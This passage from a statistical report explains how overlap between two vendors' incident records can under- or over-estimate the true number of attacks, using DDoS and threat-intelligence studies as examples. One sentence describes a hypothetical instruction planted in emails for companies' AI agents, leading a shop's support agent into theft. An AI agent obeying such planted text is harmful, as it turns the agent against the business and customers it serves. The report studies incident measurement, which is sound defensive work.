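| Estimate from the overlap | 100 | 300 | 200 |

Both vendors are much better at finding striking incidents than quiet ones, so 14 of the 15 matches are striking. The large overlap makes the vendors' coverage of all incidents look higher than it is, so the estimate is half the true number. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer here, but the figure for quiet incidents depends on a single match. A second match would reduce it from 300 to 150.

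This problem occurs in the DDoS data. Netscout's records confirmed only 2 to 6 per cent of the targets that any one of four academic instruments had detected, but 20 per cent of the targets that all four had detected. Hiesgen and colleagues think that the targets detected by all four were probably hit by large attacks that combined several methods. Similarly, if an attacker emails thousands of companies an instruction planted for their AI agents, every vendor could easily record it, but they might all miss a single theft through one shop's support agent.

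The opposite error occurs when vendors specialise or fail to recognise the same incident in each other's records. If they miss 5 of the 15 matches, the estimate rises to 300:

60 × 50 / 10 = 300

The two threat intelligence vendors that Bouwman and colleagues studied may illustrate this. They listed roughly 3,700 indicators between them and had 44 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 26,000, which is too high if the vendors concentrated on different victims.

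Vendors could reduce the matching errors by recording the time, target and method of each incident in a common format. The estimate would still leave out incidents that could not appear on either list, such as attacks on agents that run on open-weight models without vendor monitoring.
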